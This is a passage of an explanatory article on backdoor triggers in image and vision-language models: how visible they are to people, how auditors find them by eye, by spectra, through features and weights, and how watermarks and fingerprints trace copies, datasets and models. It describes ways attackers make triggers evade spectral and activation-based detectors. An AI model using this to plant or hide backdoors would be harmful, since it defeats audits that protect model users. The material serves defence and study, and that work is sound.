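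The label is one clue that a picture has been poisoned. The attackers labelled every poisoned picture "Maltese dog", whatever the breed, so an auditor who knows dogs could spot a mislabelled husky even if the flower next to it looked natural.

The other is repetition. A red flower is unremarkable in one picture but suspicious in hundreds with the same label. The collection has 15 breeds, and 5% of all the pictures carried the trigger and the label "Maltese dog". If the breeds were equally common to begin with, over 40% of the pictures with that label would contain a red flower.

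Plausibility also limits the attacker's choice of pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a red flower can look unrealistic on a vehicle, and a rainbow would look wrong in most pictures of frogs. Xiang, Miller and colleagues placed objects at random in many pictures and picked out the plausible results by hand. They did not test those choices on other viewers.

### Why correct labels don't make the pictures look normal

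In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the chosen category and keeps their labels. An auditor who checks each image against its label will find nothing wrong.

But correct labels make the trigger harder to learn. In the earlier traffic sign example, only the square could explain why a stop sign had the label "go straight". If the attacker puts the square on real "go straight" signs instead, the model can learn every label from the sign itself and ignore the square. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the trigger competing with the picture's own content. Attackers can compensate by using a stronger or more regular pattern, poisoning more pictures, or damaging the natural content so that the model has less of it to learn from, but each of these gives an auditor more to see.

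SIG, a clean-label trigger, uses faint stripes that viewers almost always recognised in both the VSSC and WaNet tests. When Yang and colleagues limited SIG to changes of 10 levels and to 20 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, it worked 0.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% at its published settings with 500 poisoned images.

Yang and colleagues' own trigger, a regular pattern, did far better within the tight limits, succeeding 95.7% of the time. Random noise of the same strength worked less than 1% of the time. The trigger also worked every time on photographs of faces. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the photographs' smooth backgrounds, and people also notice patterns most easily on such backgrounds.

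Saving the CIFAR-10 images at JPEG qualities between 50 and 85 cut the trigger's success rate to below 1%. A more robust version, which used 100 poisoned images, worked 24% of the time at quality 75 with the same trigger strength. It reached 95% only when the trigger added to images after training was twice as strong, at 20 levels, well above the 8 levels of noise that people usually spotted in the bird photographs. The stronger trigger need not appear in the training set, so someone who checks the images given to the deployed model may have a better chance of seeing it than someone who audits the training set.

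Clean-label poisoning also concentrates the altered pictures in one category. In a collection of larger photographs, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of all the training images, which amounted to 520 of the 1,300 pictures in the chosen category, or 40%. If the pattern is visible, an auditor who looks through one category at a time would see it repeatedly.

### Larger pictures

A trigger can be both faint and durable, even though a reliable model shouldn't change its answer when a picture changes slightly. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two by requiring only that most small changes leave the answer alone. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so it can change in many directions. A random edit of the same size as the trigger would typically move the picture only about 1/388 as far in the trigger's direction. The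 model can therefore react strongly to that direction and ignore nearly all random edits.

This shows that such triggers can exist, but compression removes fine detail rather than making random changes, and many faint triggers are in that detail.

Larger pictures should make a faint trigger easier to learn, just as they make a faint watermark easier to read. By the formula in the correlation example, a picture seven times as wide and high could carry a pattern one seventh as strong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*. They calculated the advantage for large photographs but tested their trigger only on digits, CIFAR-10 and Belgian traffic signs.

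The results in *Checkerboard* suggest the opposite. On 224-by-224-pixel pictures, the trigger needed 16 levels and 40% of the category to work 84% of the time, and at 12 levels it worked only half the time. The larger pictures also had more texture and came from more categories, with fewer examples of each, so size may not be the reason. Still, there is no good evidence yet that high resolution lets attackers use triggers that are both faint and durable.

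### Whether newer triggers are invisible to people

The strongest exception is the trigger for generated training pictures that Xiang and colleagues described in 2026. Briefed viewers could not pick out the poisoned pictures, but the trigger worked only about 72% of the time, so an attacker gives up some reliability to keep it invisible.

Most other recent claims of invisibility are based on computed scores, limits on pixel changes or a few example pictures. *IU* (2026) calls its trigger imperceptible at PSNRs from 26 to 34 dB, well above the 19 dB of an earlier trigger. If the change is spread evenly, those scores correspond to a typical pixel change of 5 to 13 levels, but people spotted most of the bird photographs with noise of 4 levels. The trigger's success rate was high at 28 dB and fell at 32 and 34 dB, so it became less effective while people could probably still see it.

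*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows that a trigger made by faintly blending a cartoon cat into a photograph is hard to see against a busy background but easy to see on plain white. An auditor who finds no trigger in the plain pictures should therefore not assume that the busy ones are clean.

The same paper judges a trigger related to BPP satisfactory even in its worst example pictures, but viewers in the VSSC test called 86% of the BPP pictures poisoned. The newer version may be harder to see, but the viewers' answers are better evidence than the designers' opinion of their own examples.

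*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports the same trade-off in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A trigger limited to 8 levels pushed the model's answers towards the attacker's goal less strongly than an unrestricted patch, which worked almost as well as showing the model the trigger alone. One experiment cannot show how all such models behave, but it gives no sign that they pick up faint triggers better.

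*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that changes labels and relies on features the pictures already have. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked 98.5% of the time with 0.1% of the training set poisoned, and it kept working after JPEG compression. The paper supports its claim of stealth with seven image metrics, but these matter less to a dataset auditor than the wrong labels, because the attacker has added nothing visible to the training pictures.

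"Stealth" can thus mean quite different things in different papers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares attacks on four datasets and three kinds of model, looking for traces in the images, the models' internal activity and their parameters. It concludes that neither visual inspection nor any single metric is enough to support a claim that a backdoor is stealthy.

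## Searching a set of images for hidden marks by eye and by program

Searching a whole training set for poisoned images by eye is slow and turns up mostly false alarms. People are more useful for checking small samples or images that a program has already flagged.

### One audit by eye

Suppose an auditor has 50,000 training images, of which 500 (1%) are poisoned. If the auditor does as well as Liu and colleagues' students who had seen clean examples, they will flag 311 poisoned images (62.2%) and 6,168 clean ones (12.46%). Only about 5% of the 6,479 flagged images would be poisoned, so somebody would still have to sort them. The students took a median of 66 seconds over 20 images, or 3.3 seconds each, so the initial review would take about 46 hours.

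The number of flags depends heavily on the trigger and the collection. At the students' rates, the auditor would flag 445 of the 500 marked images if the trigger were a patch, but only 89 if it were the WaNet warp. The auditor would wrongly flag fewer than 2,800 images in a collection of ordinary photographs, and about 15,000 in a collection of digits set against patches of photographs.

People would probably do worse in a real audit than the students did. In the side-by-side version of the test, nine in ten pairs were altered, and the proportion may have been similar in the single-image version. Altered images would likely be much rarer in a real audit, and people tend to miss more of them when they seldom find any. The students also judged only 20 images each, while an audit may involve thousands.

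A second reviewer could check the flagged images. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, 193 poisoned and 769 clean images would still be flagged, and 20% of the flags would be right. But a clean image that looks odd to one person will often look odd to another, so the real gain would be smaller.

A random sample is much cheaper. Checking 300 images takes about 17 minutes, and the chance of correctly flagging at least one poisoned image is

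1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.622)³⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

The auditor would also flag about 37 clean images. The auditor can't tell from the number of flags whether the collection contains marked images, because a sample from a clean collection would also produce about 37, give or take 6.

The auditor should look for repeated marks rather than odd-looking images. Clean images can look odd for many reasons, such as a blurred wing or a bad crop, but many poisoned images share the same square or stripes. To see a repeat, the auditor has to notice at least two poisoned images. The chance of that is about 56% with 300 images and 85% with about 540.

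Sorting the sample by label also helps. If about 1% of a collection is poisoned, the collection has ten equal categories, and all the poisoned images have the same label, they make up about a tenth of that category, or about three in a page of 30 images. Sorting won't work for triggers that differ from image to image, such as SSBA's faint pattern.

### Aids that make faint marks visible

An auditor who has the original can subtract it from the suspect image, multiply the difference and add the result to mid-grey. At a factor of 20, a change of 2 levels becomes one of 40, which is easy to see. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) multiplied one trigger by 5 to display it in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*.

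The two images have to line up exactly, because a shift of one pixel fills the residual with the outlines of objects in the picture. An extra round of compression also adds speckle. A vivid residual in a paper is not evidence that people can see the mark, because its vividness depends on the amplification factor. At a factor of 20, any change of more than 6 levels becomes pure black or white, so a faint mark and a bold one can look alike.

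Stretching the contrast works without an original if the image is flat. In a black picture, the auditor might spread the values from 0 to 4 over the full range of 0 to 255, so that a pixel at 2 turns mid-grey. This also makes small compression errors as conspicuous as the mark. A black picture shows only the half of the mark that raises pixel values, because they can't go below 0, and a white picture shows only the half that lowers them.

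Averaging many images brings out what they have in common, because random differences shrink by a factor equal to the square root of the number of images. If pixel values vary by 50 levels between photographs, the average of 200 photographs still varies by about 3.5 levels, which would hide a mark of 1 level. But if the images are nearly black and vary by only 2 levels, the average of 200 varies by about 0.14 levels, and the same mark stands out.

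Averaging can also expose a patch in a training set. If a tenth of the 5,000 images in one category have a square patch that brightens the corner by 150 levels, the patch will make that part of the category's average image 15 levels brighter. Random variation in the average is about 0.7 levels.

Averaging reveals a pattern only if it is the same and in the same place in each image. Averaging copies that carry different marks weakens the marks, which matters for tracing leaks. Other shared features also remain after averaging, such as a camera's fixed sensor noise, dark corners from a lens, or sky at the top of most landscapes. An auditor therefore needs to compare the result with the average of a similar number of unmarked images from the same source.

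The last aid is a frequency spectrum, which shows how much coarse and fine detail the images contain. A program breaks each image into ripples of different fineness, as JPEG does with small blocks, and plots the average strength of each ripple. Moving a pattern mostly doesn't change these strengths, so a spectrum can reveal a trigger that appears in a different place each time. Zeng and colleagues averaged the strengths over 10,000 of CIFAR-10's tiny images and over 1,000 photographs of faces. The auditor again needs clean images for comparison, and these must have been resized and compressed in the same way, because both steps also change fine detail.

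### The SynthID pattern on black images

Weatherbed (2026) reports in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge, that in April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny had Google's Gemini make 200 plain black or white pictures, then stretched their contrast and averaged them. The developer identified the colourful pattern that appeared on black as SynthID, Google's watermark.

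Aloshdenny also released software for weakening the mark, but said it could only confuse the detector, not delete the mark. A Google spokesperson denied that the tool could "systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Weatherbed, who hadn't tried the tool, concluded that SynthID did not appear to have been reverse-engineered, at least not in a way that would let unskilled people remove or add the mark.

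The amplified pictures suggest that part of the mark stays much the same from one black picture to the next, since a pattern that changed every time would have faded in the average. They are not evidence that people can see SynthID in normal use. The developer described every nonzero pixel as the watermark, which goes too far, because compression and the generator can also leave stray values. Outsiders can't check for this by comparing with unmarked Gemini pictures, because Google marks them all.

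SynthID was still in use in July 2026, when it exposed a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell even after people had shared screenshots of it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This shows the mark can survive ordinary sharing, but it doesn't test the developer's tool.

Someone with a watermark's secret key can often find the mark without these aids. *Where is the Watermark?* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) describes a program that maps where an invisible mark lies. The key divides the possible values of certain coefficients into allowed and forbidden ranges, which differ between blocks of the picture. The embedder moves every one of these coefficients into an allowed range, and the reader counts how many are still in one. In an unmarked picture, about half will be in an allowed range by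 chance.

Such maps also give false alarms. In one unmarked picture, the program classed 8.3% of the area as watermarked. Plain areas may be part of the cause, because their coefficients are nearly equal and so all fall in the same range, which may happen to be an allowed one.

### Why a program can find what people miss

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of the variation is in broad patterns. On average, a pattern ten times as fine has only about a hundredth of the power. A faint mark that would be lost among the broad patterns can therefore be the strongest of the fine ones. People see very fine patterns poorly, but a program can pick out the mark because the picture contains very little else at that scale.

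Zeng and colleagues examined eight kinds of trigger and found unusually strong fine detail in the spectra of all of them. They explain that a patch has sharp edges, that blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and that image generators leave fine traces in the triggers they make when they enlarge small grids of numbers into pictures.

They then trained a detector on clean images and copies they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The training data included none of the actual triggers. For comparison, they trained a second detector on the pixels instead of the spectra. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published accuracies.

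| | Detector using spectra | Detector using pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets square | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Second image blended in | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Faint noise everywhere | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Averaged over all the triggers and three collections, the spectrum detector caught 98.5% of the altered images. In the audit of 50,000 images, a detector as good as the one for CIFAR-10 would flag about 490 poisoned and 1,140 clean images, so 30% of its flags would be right, compared with 5% for a person. Someone could look through all 1,630 in an hour and a half. If that person did as well as the students, about 305 poisoned and 142 clean images would remain. (This again assumes that the program and the person make independent mistakes.)

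That result is close to a best case, because the detector had trained on clean images from the same collection. When Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 and used it on German traffic signs, it wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies lowered this rate to 17%, but the detector then caught only 46% of the signs with a blended trigger, down from 96%.

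A collection that contains AI-generated images is also a problem, since generators can leave similar traces in pictures that nobody has poisoned.

Attack designers have since adapted. Zeng and colleagues themselves built a smooth trigger with no unusual fine detail, which worked 97% of the time on CIFAR-10. Training the detector on other smoothed patterns did not help it find this one. After training on the smooth trigger itself, the detector was right about 82% of the time and caught 89% of images with other smoothed triggers.

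*LADDER* (2024) describes a trigger that changes only a few of an image's lower frequencies and leaves nothing unusual in a spectrum averaged over 1,000 images. The paper tentatively proposes also checking how quickly the strength of the frequencies falls as they get higher. In tests for *3S-Attack* (2025), a frequency detector did well against some triggers but not others.

An unusual spectrum is still a good reason to look more closely, but a normal one is no longer good evidence that a collection is clean. Newer triggers that avoid fine detail may be easier to see, because people notice coarser patterns more readily. Someone would have to show these triggers to viewers to find out.

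### Inspecting the model's features and weights

A trigger that goes unnoticed in the images may still leave signs in the model. In their 2026 paper on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues group defences by whether they work on the images, the model's internal features or its weights (the numbers adjusted in training).

Features are the numbers a model computes from an image on the way to its answer. In activation clustering, a program runs every training image through the trained model, records the features from a late stage, and uses them to sort the images within each category into groups. If an attacker has marked stop signs with a square and labelled them "go straight", the model identifies those images by the square but real "go straight" signs by the arrow, so the two kinds of image tend to form separate groups.

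*3S-Attack* found this check particularly strong and concluded that evading it is extremely hard for an attacker who doesn't control the training. *FreqDoor* (2026) also notes that changes a person would hardly see can still be distinguishable in the features. But a category can also split for harmless reasons, such as some ships being at sea and others in dock. A person can often tell whether a split is harmless by looking at a few dozen images from each group.

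Other programs examine the trained model without the training images. For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign any image to that category. If one category needs a much smaller change than the rest, it may be the target of a backdoor. This works best for small patches. Zeng and colleagues say that such methods fail on smooth triggers because they often assume the trigger is a patch. In one of *3S-Attack*'s tests, the suspicious category stayed below the alarm threshold.

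Another approach is to train a program to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Zeng and colleagues tested one such program on models with their smooth trigger. It scored 0.08, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because it nearly always ranked the backdoored models as less suspicious than the clean ones. After training on smooth triggers, it scored 0.69.

Finding the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor that a model has already learned. Abad and colleagues applied several repairs that reduced the original trigger's success to chance, but other patterns could still set off the same backdoor more than 90% of the time. An auditor who finds poisoned images after training should therefore remove them and retrain the model from scratch if possible, instead of only blocking the known trigger.

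### Watermarks that no program should find without the key

Some watermark designers try to hide a mark from people and also from every practical program that lacks the key. Cao and colleagues explain that designers generally assume an opponent may know how the method works, so only the key has to stay secret.

Cryptographers define undetectability by means of a game. A program can request as many pictures as it likes from an image generator that marks either all of its pictures or none. It must then say which. Let *H* be how often the program says "marked" when the generator does mark its pictures, and *F* how often it says so when the generator doesn't. These are its detection and false-alarm rates. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient program without the key,

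|*H* − *F*| is negligible

"Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

Being undetectable by any efficient program is a much stricter standard than being invisible to people. If no efficient program can tell marked images from unmarked ones, then people can't either, assuming an efficient program could imitate human sight, and no practical quality score can drop noticeably. But a program may still easily find a mark that people can't see.

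In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) tested whether an ordinary image classifier could detect several watermarks without the key. For each watermark, they trained the classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures, it was 100% accurate for every watermark except their own, for which it was 50% accurate.

Gunn and colleagues point out that marks added to finished pictures can't meet the definition without extra assumptions, because anyone who has the original can compare the two. They put their mark in the random numbers from which the generator starts, as in Gaussian Shading.

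Google's engineers had warned that such marks might make pictures less varied, and Gunn and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading does. They made 100 pictures from each of ten prompts and used LPIPS to measure how much pictures from the same prompt differed. The average difference was 0.757 without a mark and 0.650 with Gaussian Shading, and the similarity among the marked pictures was easy to see.

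Gunn and colleagues avoid this by giving the starting numbers a new arrangement of plus and minus signs for each picture. The signs come from a pseudorandom code, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The signs look random but follow a hidden rule. In the simplest version of the code, the key lists groups of three positions, and the three signs in each group usually multiply to plus.

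Suppose deliberate randomness and later edits leave 20% of the signs wrong. A group then passes the test about 61% of the time, compared with 50% in an unmarked picture. Over 1,000 groups, the reader would count about 608 passes instead of 500. Chance alone typically shifts the count by only 16. Larger groups make the rule harder to discover without the key, but wrong signs also lower their pass rate more. With seven signs in a group, the pass rate would be only 51%.

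The classifier's failure is only weak evidence of undetectability, because an undetectable mark must by definition evade every efficient program, and neural networks are known to be bad at learning hidden rules of this kind. Gunn and colleagues also used settings that their proof does not cover, and they advise against relying on the mark where undetectability is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that, under some realistic settings, a program can detect marks of this type with about four million operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

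Newer designs have the same goal. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) also uses pseudorandom codes, whose security depends on the assumption that it is hard to find a secret rule from many equations when some of them are wrong. *Reject and Report* (2026) is also meant to expose forgery. Its mark contains a short code computed from a first version of the picture, presumably so that a mark copied onto a different picture won't match.

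*Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) reports weaknesses in three other ways of building pseudorandom codes. A program can detect the first kind of code by comparing pairs of positions across enough samples. The second is harder to detect but tolerates too few errors for practical use. The third is known to be safe only against programs with limited memory.

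## Choosing visible or hidden marks to trace copies, datasets and models

Hiding a mark makes it less robust or reduces its payload, so it is worth doing only if someone who noticed the mark could cause trouble. Who that might be and what they could do depend on whether the mark is meant to trace a leaked copy, a stolen dataset or a stolen model.

### Fingerprints and content hashes

An owner adds a fingerprint to trace copies, a dataset or a model. A content hash is a short code that a program computes from an unmarked image to find that image again in a database. Many sources also call this hash a fingerprint, including Kazempourradi and colleagues and the European Union's code of practice on AI-generated content.

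A simple hash program shrinks an image to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Compression rarely changes many of these 64 bits, so the program reports a match if the codes for two images differ in only a few bits.

A hash changes nothing in the image, so nobody can notice it, and it also works for pictures published long ago. But it cannot show who leaked a copy, since identical copies have the same hash. Large databases also produce false matches. With 10 million images and a false-match rate of one in 10 million per comparison, each lookup returns one wrong image on average. At that rate, the best method that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested still recognised 75.5% of edited images.

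Detectors for all versions of the TrustMark watermark reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. In a leak investigation, such an error could lead to a false accusation. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for the specific payload the verifier expects rather than for any mark.

An owner can use both a watermark and a hash, but adding the watermark can change the hash. With ISCC, a standard hash, watermarking changed the code so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their originals. Owners should therefore compute the hash from the marked image. If every copy has a different mark, they may need to store several hashes.

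### Marks that differ from copy to copy

The typical leaker is someone who received a copy legitimately, such as a cinema employee or a colleague. The owner gives each copy a number and keeps a list of who received which. The payload can be short, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 copies. A leaker who notices the mark may crop it out or leak someone else's copy. Film studios also care about complaints from viewers who notice the mark.

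Studios used to print small dot patterns on 35mm film to identify which print a pirate had copied. The critic Jim Emerson quotes a film writer who compared the pattern to a Braille character and usually noticed one in every third reel or so, especially in bright scenes. At about six reels for a two-hour film, that is about two per film. Ordinary viewers probably saw fewer because they didn't know where to look. However, one person who had just watched *Kill Bill* called the dots extremely distracting.

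*Motion picture anti-piracy coding*, a patent for a different system, says repeating the dots makes the public more likely to see them. People might then be distracted, or think the cinema shows poor prints. The applicants had a reason to criticise the older system, but the film writer's account supports their claim about visibility.

Another patent, *Motion picture encoding and counterfeit tracking system and method*, proposes marks that look like dust, scratches or colour defects. Each mark represents one digit of the print's number and appears in its own frame. Viewers may see the blemish but have no reason to suspect a code, much as people saw the Nashville filter without finding it suspicious. The visible defects could still hurt the cinema's reputation.

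In 2006, an industry consultant told MIT Technology Review, in *Preventing Movie Piracy*, that marks on film had to be completely hidden from audiences. Digital projection made this easier. According to Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines*, the industry's 2020 specification recommends a forensic watermark in every frame, which can trace a recording to a single showing. A detector can combine evidence from thousands of frames, so the mark in each frame can be much fainter than a dot that must be readable by itself.

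Colour laser printers use a mark that readers seldom notice. Bruce Schneier's *Secret Forensic Codes in Color Laser Printers* describes the code used by Xerox's DocuColor series, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had deciphered. The printer covers every colour page with repeats of a 15-by-8 grid of tiny yellow dots. Each grid holds 98 bits of data, including the printer's serial number and the time of printing, and the other 22 positions help correct errors.

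Small yellow dots on a printed page are hard to see because yellow ink mainly absorbs blue light, which contributes little to how bright the paper looks, and people see fine detail mostly through differences in brightness. The dots become much easier to see under a magnifying glass and a blue lamp. There seem to be no published tests of how often readers notice them unaided, but their size and colour suggest that readers rarely do.

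Because the grid repeats, an investigator may be able to identify the printer from a scrap of paper. The grid identifies only a machine and a time, so the owner still has to find out who was using the printer. A leaker who knows about the dots can use a different printer.

### When several leakers combine their copies

Recipients can also work together to weaken the marks. In the earlier correlation example, the owner's reader gives a marked picture an average score of 10.2 and reports a mark when the score is above 3.09. Suppose four people have copies with different random patterns and average them. The picture stays the same, but each pattern shrinks to a quarter of its strength, so its score falls to about 2.6, below the threshold. The averaged picture also looks slightly better than any one copy, because the four patterns partly cancel.

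Scores vary by chance, so each leaker's pattern still has about a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold of 3.09, and the owner has about a 76% chance of catching at least one of the four. But one innocent person in a thousand would exceed it too, so with 1,000 recipients the owner should expect one false accusation per leak. Cutting the risk of any false accusation to one in a thousand requires a threshold of about 4.75, which reduces the chance of catching at least one leaker to about 6%.

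The owner can do much better by using the original picture, which someone investigating a leak usually has. Subtracting it removes most of what acted as noise. If compression and other edits leave noise of 5 levels instead of 50, all the scores are ten times as high. The average of four copies then scores about 26, and the leakers would need to combine at least 22 copies to get below 4.75. (The leaked picture and the original must line up exactly.)

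Even if the marks are invisible, anyone with two copies can subtract one from the other, which cancels out the picture and leaves only the places where the marks differ. A collusion-resistant code relies on the places where the marks agree, which subtraction doesn't reveal.

Suppose each copy carries a random 136-bit payload, and the reader of the averaged picture recovers whichever value most copies had, or guesses if there is a tie. Of the 136 bits:

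- About 17 are the same in all four copies, so averaging does not weaken them.
- About 68 split three to one, and the majority value survives at half strength.
- About 51 split evenly and cancel out.

Each leaker's payload will match the recovered bits in about 94 places. An innocent person's payload will match in about 68, and fewer than one in 100,000 such payloads would reach 94. With eight leakers, each leaker's match falls to about 87, which roughly one in a thousand innocent people's payloads would reach. A random payload can therefore expose leakers only when the group is small. These figures are a best case, because a real watermark reader would get some of the weakened bits wrong.

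Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes specifically for this problem in the 1990s. In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a much shorter kind, with a length of

100 × *c*² × ln(1/ε) bits

where *c* is the largest group of leakers that the code must withstand and ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent person. For four leakers and a chance of one in a million, that is about 22,100 bits. Later versions need far fewer, but the length still grows with the square of the group's size. A film can spread a long code over its frames, while a single picture with a robust 136-bit mark has too little room.

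### Marks that survive training

The owner of a dataset wants to know whether somebody trained a model on it without permission. Usually the owner can query the model but can't see its training set, so the mark has to leave a measurable trace in any model trained on the images. The thief preparing the data must not notice the mark, because a thief who sees it can delete the marked images or cover the marks before training.

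An owner can trace a dataset by planting a backdoor in it, such as the BadNets square, then counting how often the suspect model gives the chosen label to new pictures with the square. The trace is strong, but people notice such patches about 90% of the time. If half the images have one, a thief will see the patches on the first page of images. The wrong labels on the patched images also make the dataset less useful to honest customers.

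Fainter methods keep the correct labels. One is radioactive data, from a 2020 paper by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues. For each category, the owner picks a secret direction, which is a particular combination of the features that a model computes from an image. The owner then changes each marked image slightly so that its features move in its category's direction. A model trained on these images learns to treat the direction as a sign of the category, so it does slightly better on marked images than on unmarked ones. Sablayrolles and colleagues could detect this even when only 1% of the training images were marked.

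Another method hides a second picture in training images. In one experiment, researchers faintly blended pictures of clothing into half of CIFAR-10's training images, using a different kind of garment for each category. The resulting model also learned to classify the clothing. When shown the hidden clothing pictures on a plain averaged background, it gave the matching category 63.7% of the time. A model trained on unmarked images did so 10.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

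The same researchers tried several other marks. Accuracy in the table is for ordinary test images.

| Mark in the training images | Model's accuracy | Trace in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.8% | – |
| BadNets square, wrong labels | 89.1% | Chosen label for 96.8% of images with the square |
| Second image blended in, wrong labels | 82.4% | Chosen label for 87.8% of images with the blend |
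| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with correct labels | 93.6% | Chosen label for 45.2% of images with the trigger |
| Radioactive data | 91.9% | Average error penalty of 0.33 on marked images and 0.38 on unmarked ones |
| Hidden clothing | 92.5% | Matching category for 63.7% of hidden patterns |

The accuracies are not fully comparable, because Sleeper Agent marked half of one category while the other methods marked half of the whole collection. Sleeper Agent's result also depended on the kind of model. It fell to 16.7% on a different kind, where the hidden clothing scored 69.4%.

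The visible square left the strongest trace, but the hidden clothing provides enough evidence for most purposes. If the owner had paired the ten garments with the ten categories at random and kept the pairing secret, an innocent model that gives each garment a different category would have about a one in 1,700 chance of getting six or more pairs right. The owner has to count garment-category pairs rather than individual images, because a model that mistakes one hidden shirt for a cat may do the same with every other shirt, so 1,000 shirts are not 1,000 independent tests.

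It is less certain that people would overlook the clothing mark. The researchers didn't test it with viewers. They measured its visibility with SSIM, an image-similarity score, and reported averages between 0.95 and 0.99 in different experiments. The visible BadNets square also scored about 0.95, so a score that high doesn't show that people would miss a mark. Weaker versions of the clothing mark left a weaker trace, which limits how faint the owner can make it.

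A thief can also use auditors' programs to look for marks, especially if the unmarked images are public. A faint dataset mark is probably most useful against somebody who copies a large collection without examining it closely.

### Proving who owns a model

The owner of a stolen model needs to show that someone else's service uses it. The thief can inspect every image sent to the service, and can refuse to answer or give a false answer.

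In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor to identify stolen copies of a model. They trained the model to give randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract images, in addition to its ordinary task. An independently trained model with ten categories would match about 10 of these labels by chance, while a stolen copy would match nearly all of them. The owner can also deposit an encrypted record of the images and labels in advance, to show that they weren't made up after a dispute began.

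Abstract art is an unusual query for a service that sorts photographs. Dorjan Hitaj and Luigi Mancini pointed out in 2018 that a thief could therefore train a program to recognise such queries and avoid returning the model's real output.

However, the thief would have to recognise most of the queries. If an owner accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of accusing an innocent company, 21 correct labels out of 100 are enough. A thief who spots 80 of the queries and answers those at random will get about 28 right. To bring the expected score below 21, the thief has to spot about 88. That may be easy with abstract art, but it would be much harder if the queries looked like those of ordinary customers.

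*How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a hidden mark. The researchers trained a network to blend the owner's logo into ordinary pictures so faintly that they looked almost unchanged, and trained the owner's model to give these pictures chosen labels. They tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of model, and could verify ownership of all 15.

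A marked image has to get past software as well as look ordinary to a person, because a service that answers thousands of queries an hour would screen them with a program. A thief with a detector as good as Zeng and colleagues' was on CIFAR-10 could give random answers to every flagged query with little effect on ordinary customers. But on unfamiliar images, the detector's false alarms would ruin the service.

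Later work found problems that hiding the trigger better can't solve. A thief can copy a model by training a new one on its answers to ordinary pictures. Those pictures don't contain the trigger, so the new model may never learn the backdoor. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. They trained the original model to use the same internal features for classifying ordinary pictures and for responding to the trigger, so that a copy that learns the first task is more likely to learn the second. In 2022 Nils Lukas and colleagues tested many published ways of marking image classifiers against known removal methods and concluded that none was robust in practice.

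A successful ownership test is good evidence if the owner registered the images and labels beforehand. A failed test is much less conclusive, because either the model might not be stolen or the thief might have removed the mark.

### When people are supposed to see the mark

Visibility helps when a mark is meant to deter people. A photo agency's logo makes a preview less useful to people who haven't paid. Printing a recipient's name across a confidential page reminds them that the owner could trace a leak. But in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017) showed that software can automatically remove a logo that appears in the same form on many pictures. An owner can also add a hidden fingerprint, in case a leaker removes only the visible name.

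A visible label is also the simplest way to tell the public that a picture is artificial. With a hidden watermark, viewers find out only if somebody runs a detector, and people check only a small fraction of the pictures they see.

The EU tested designs for its "AI" icon with people in several member states. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that people noticed all the designs well, but adding a word such as "modified" made the icon significantly more noticeable and clearer. A high detection rate is the goal for a label like this. It would also be worth testing whether people start to assume that unlabelled pictures are real.

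### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a machine-readable way (Article 50(2)). Anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial (Article 50(4)), and the disclosure must be clear and made by the time viewers first see the deepfake (Article 50(5)). The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

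The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but the code of practice, published in June 2026, currently calls for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images that people can share online. Together, these should withstand ordinary edits such as compression, cropping, screenshots and printing, as far as technically feasible. A content hash is optional and isn't sufficient by itself. For deepfakes, the code calls for a visible "AI" icon or an equivalent label, normally on the image itself, with more flexible placement for art and satire.

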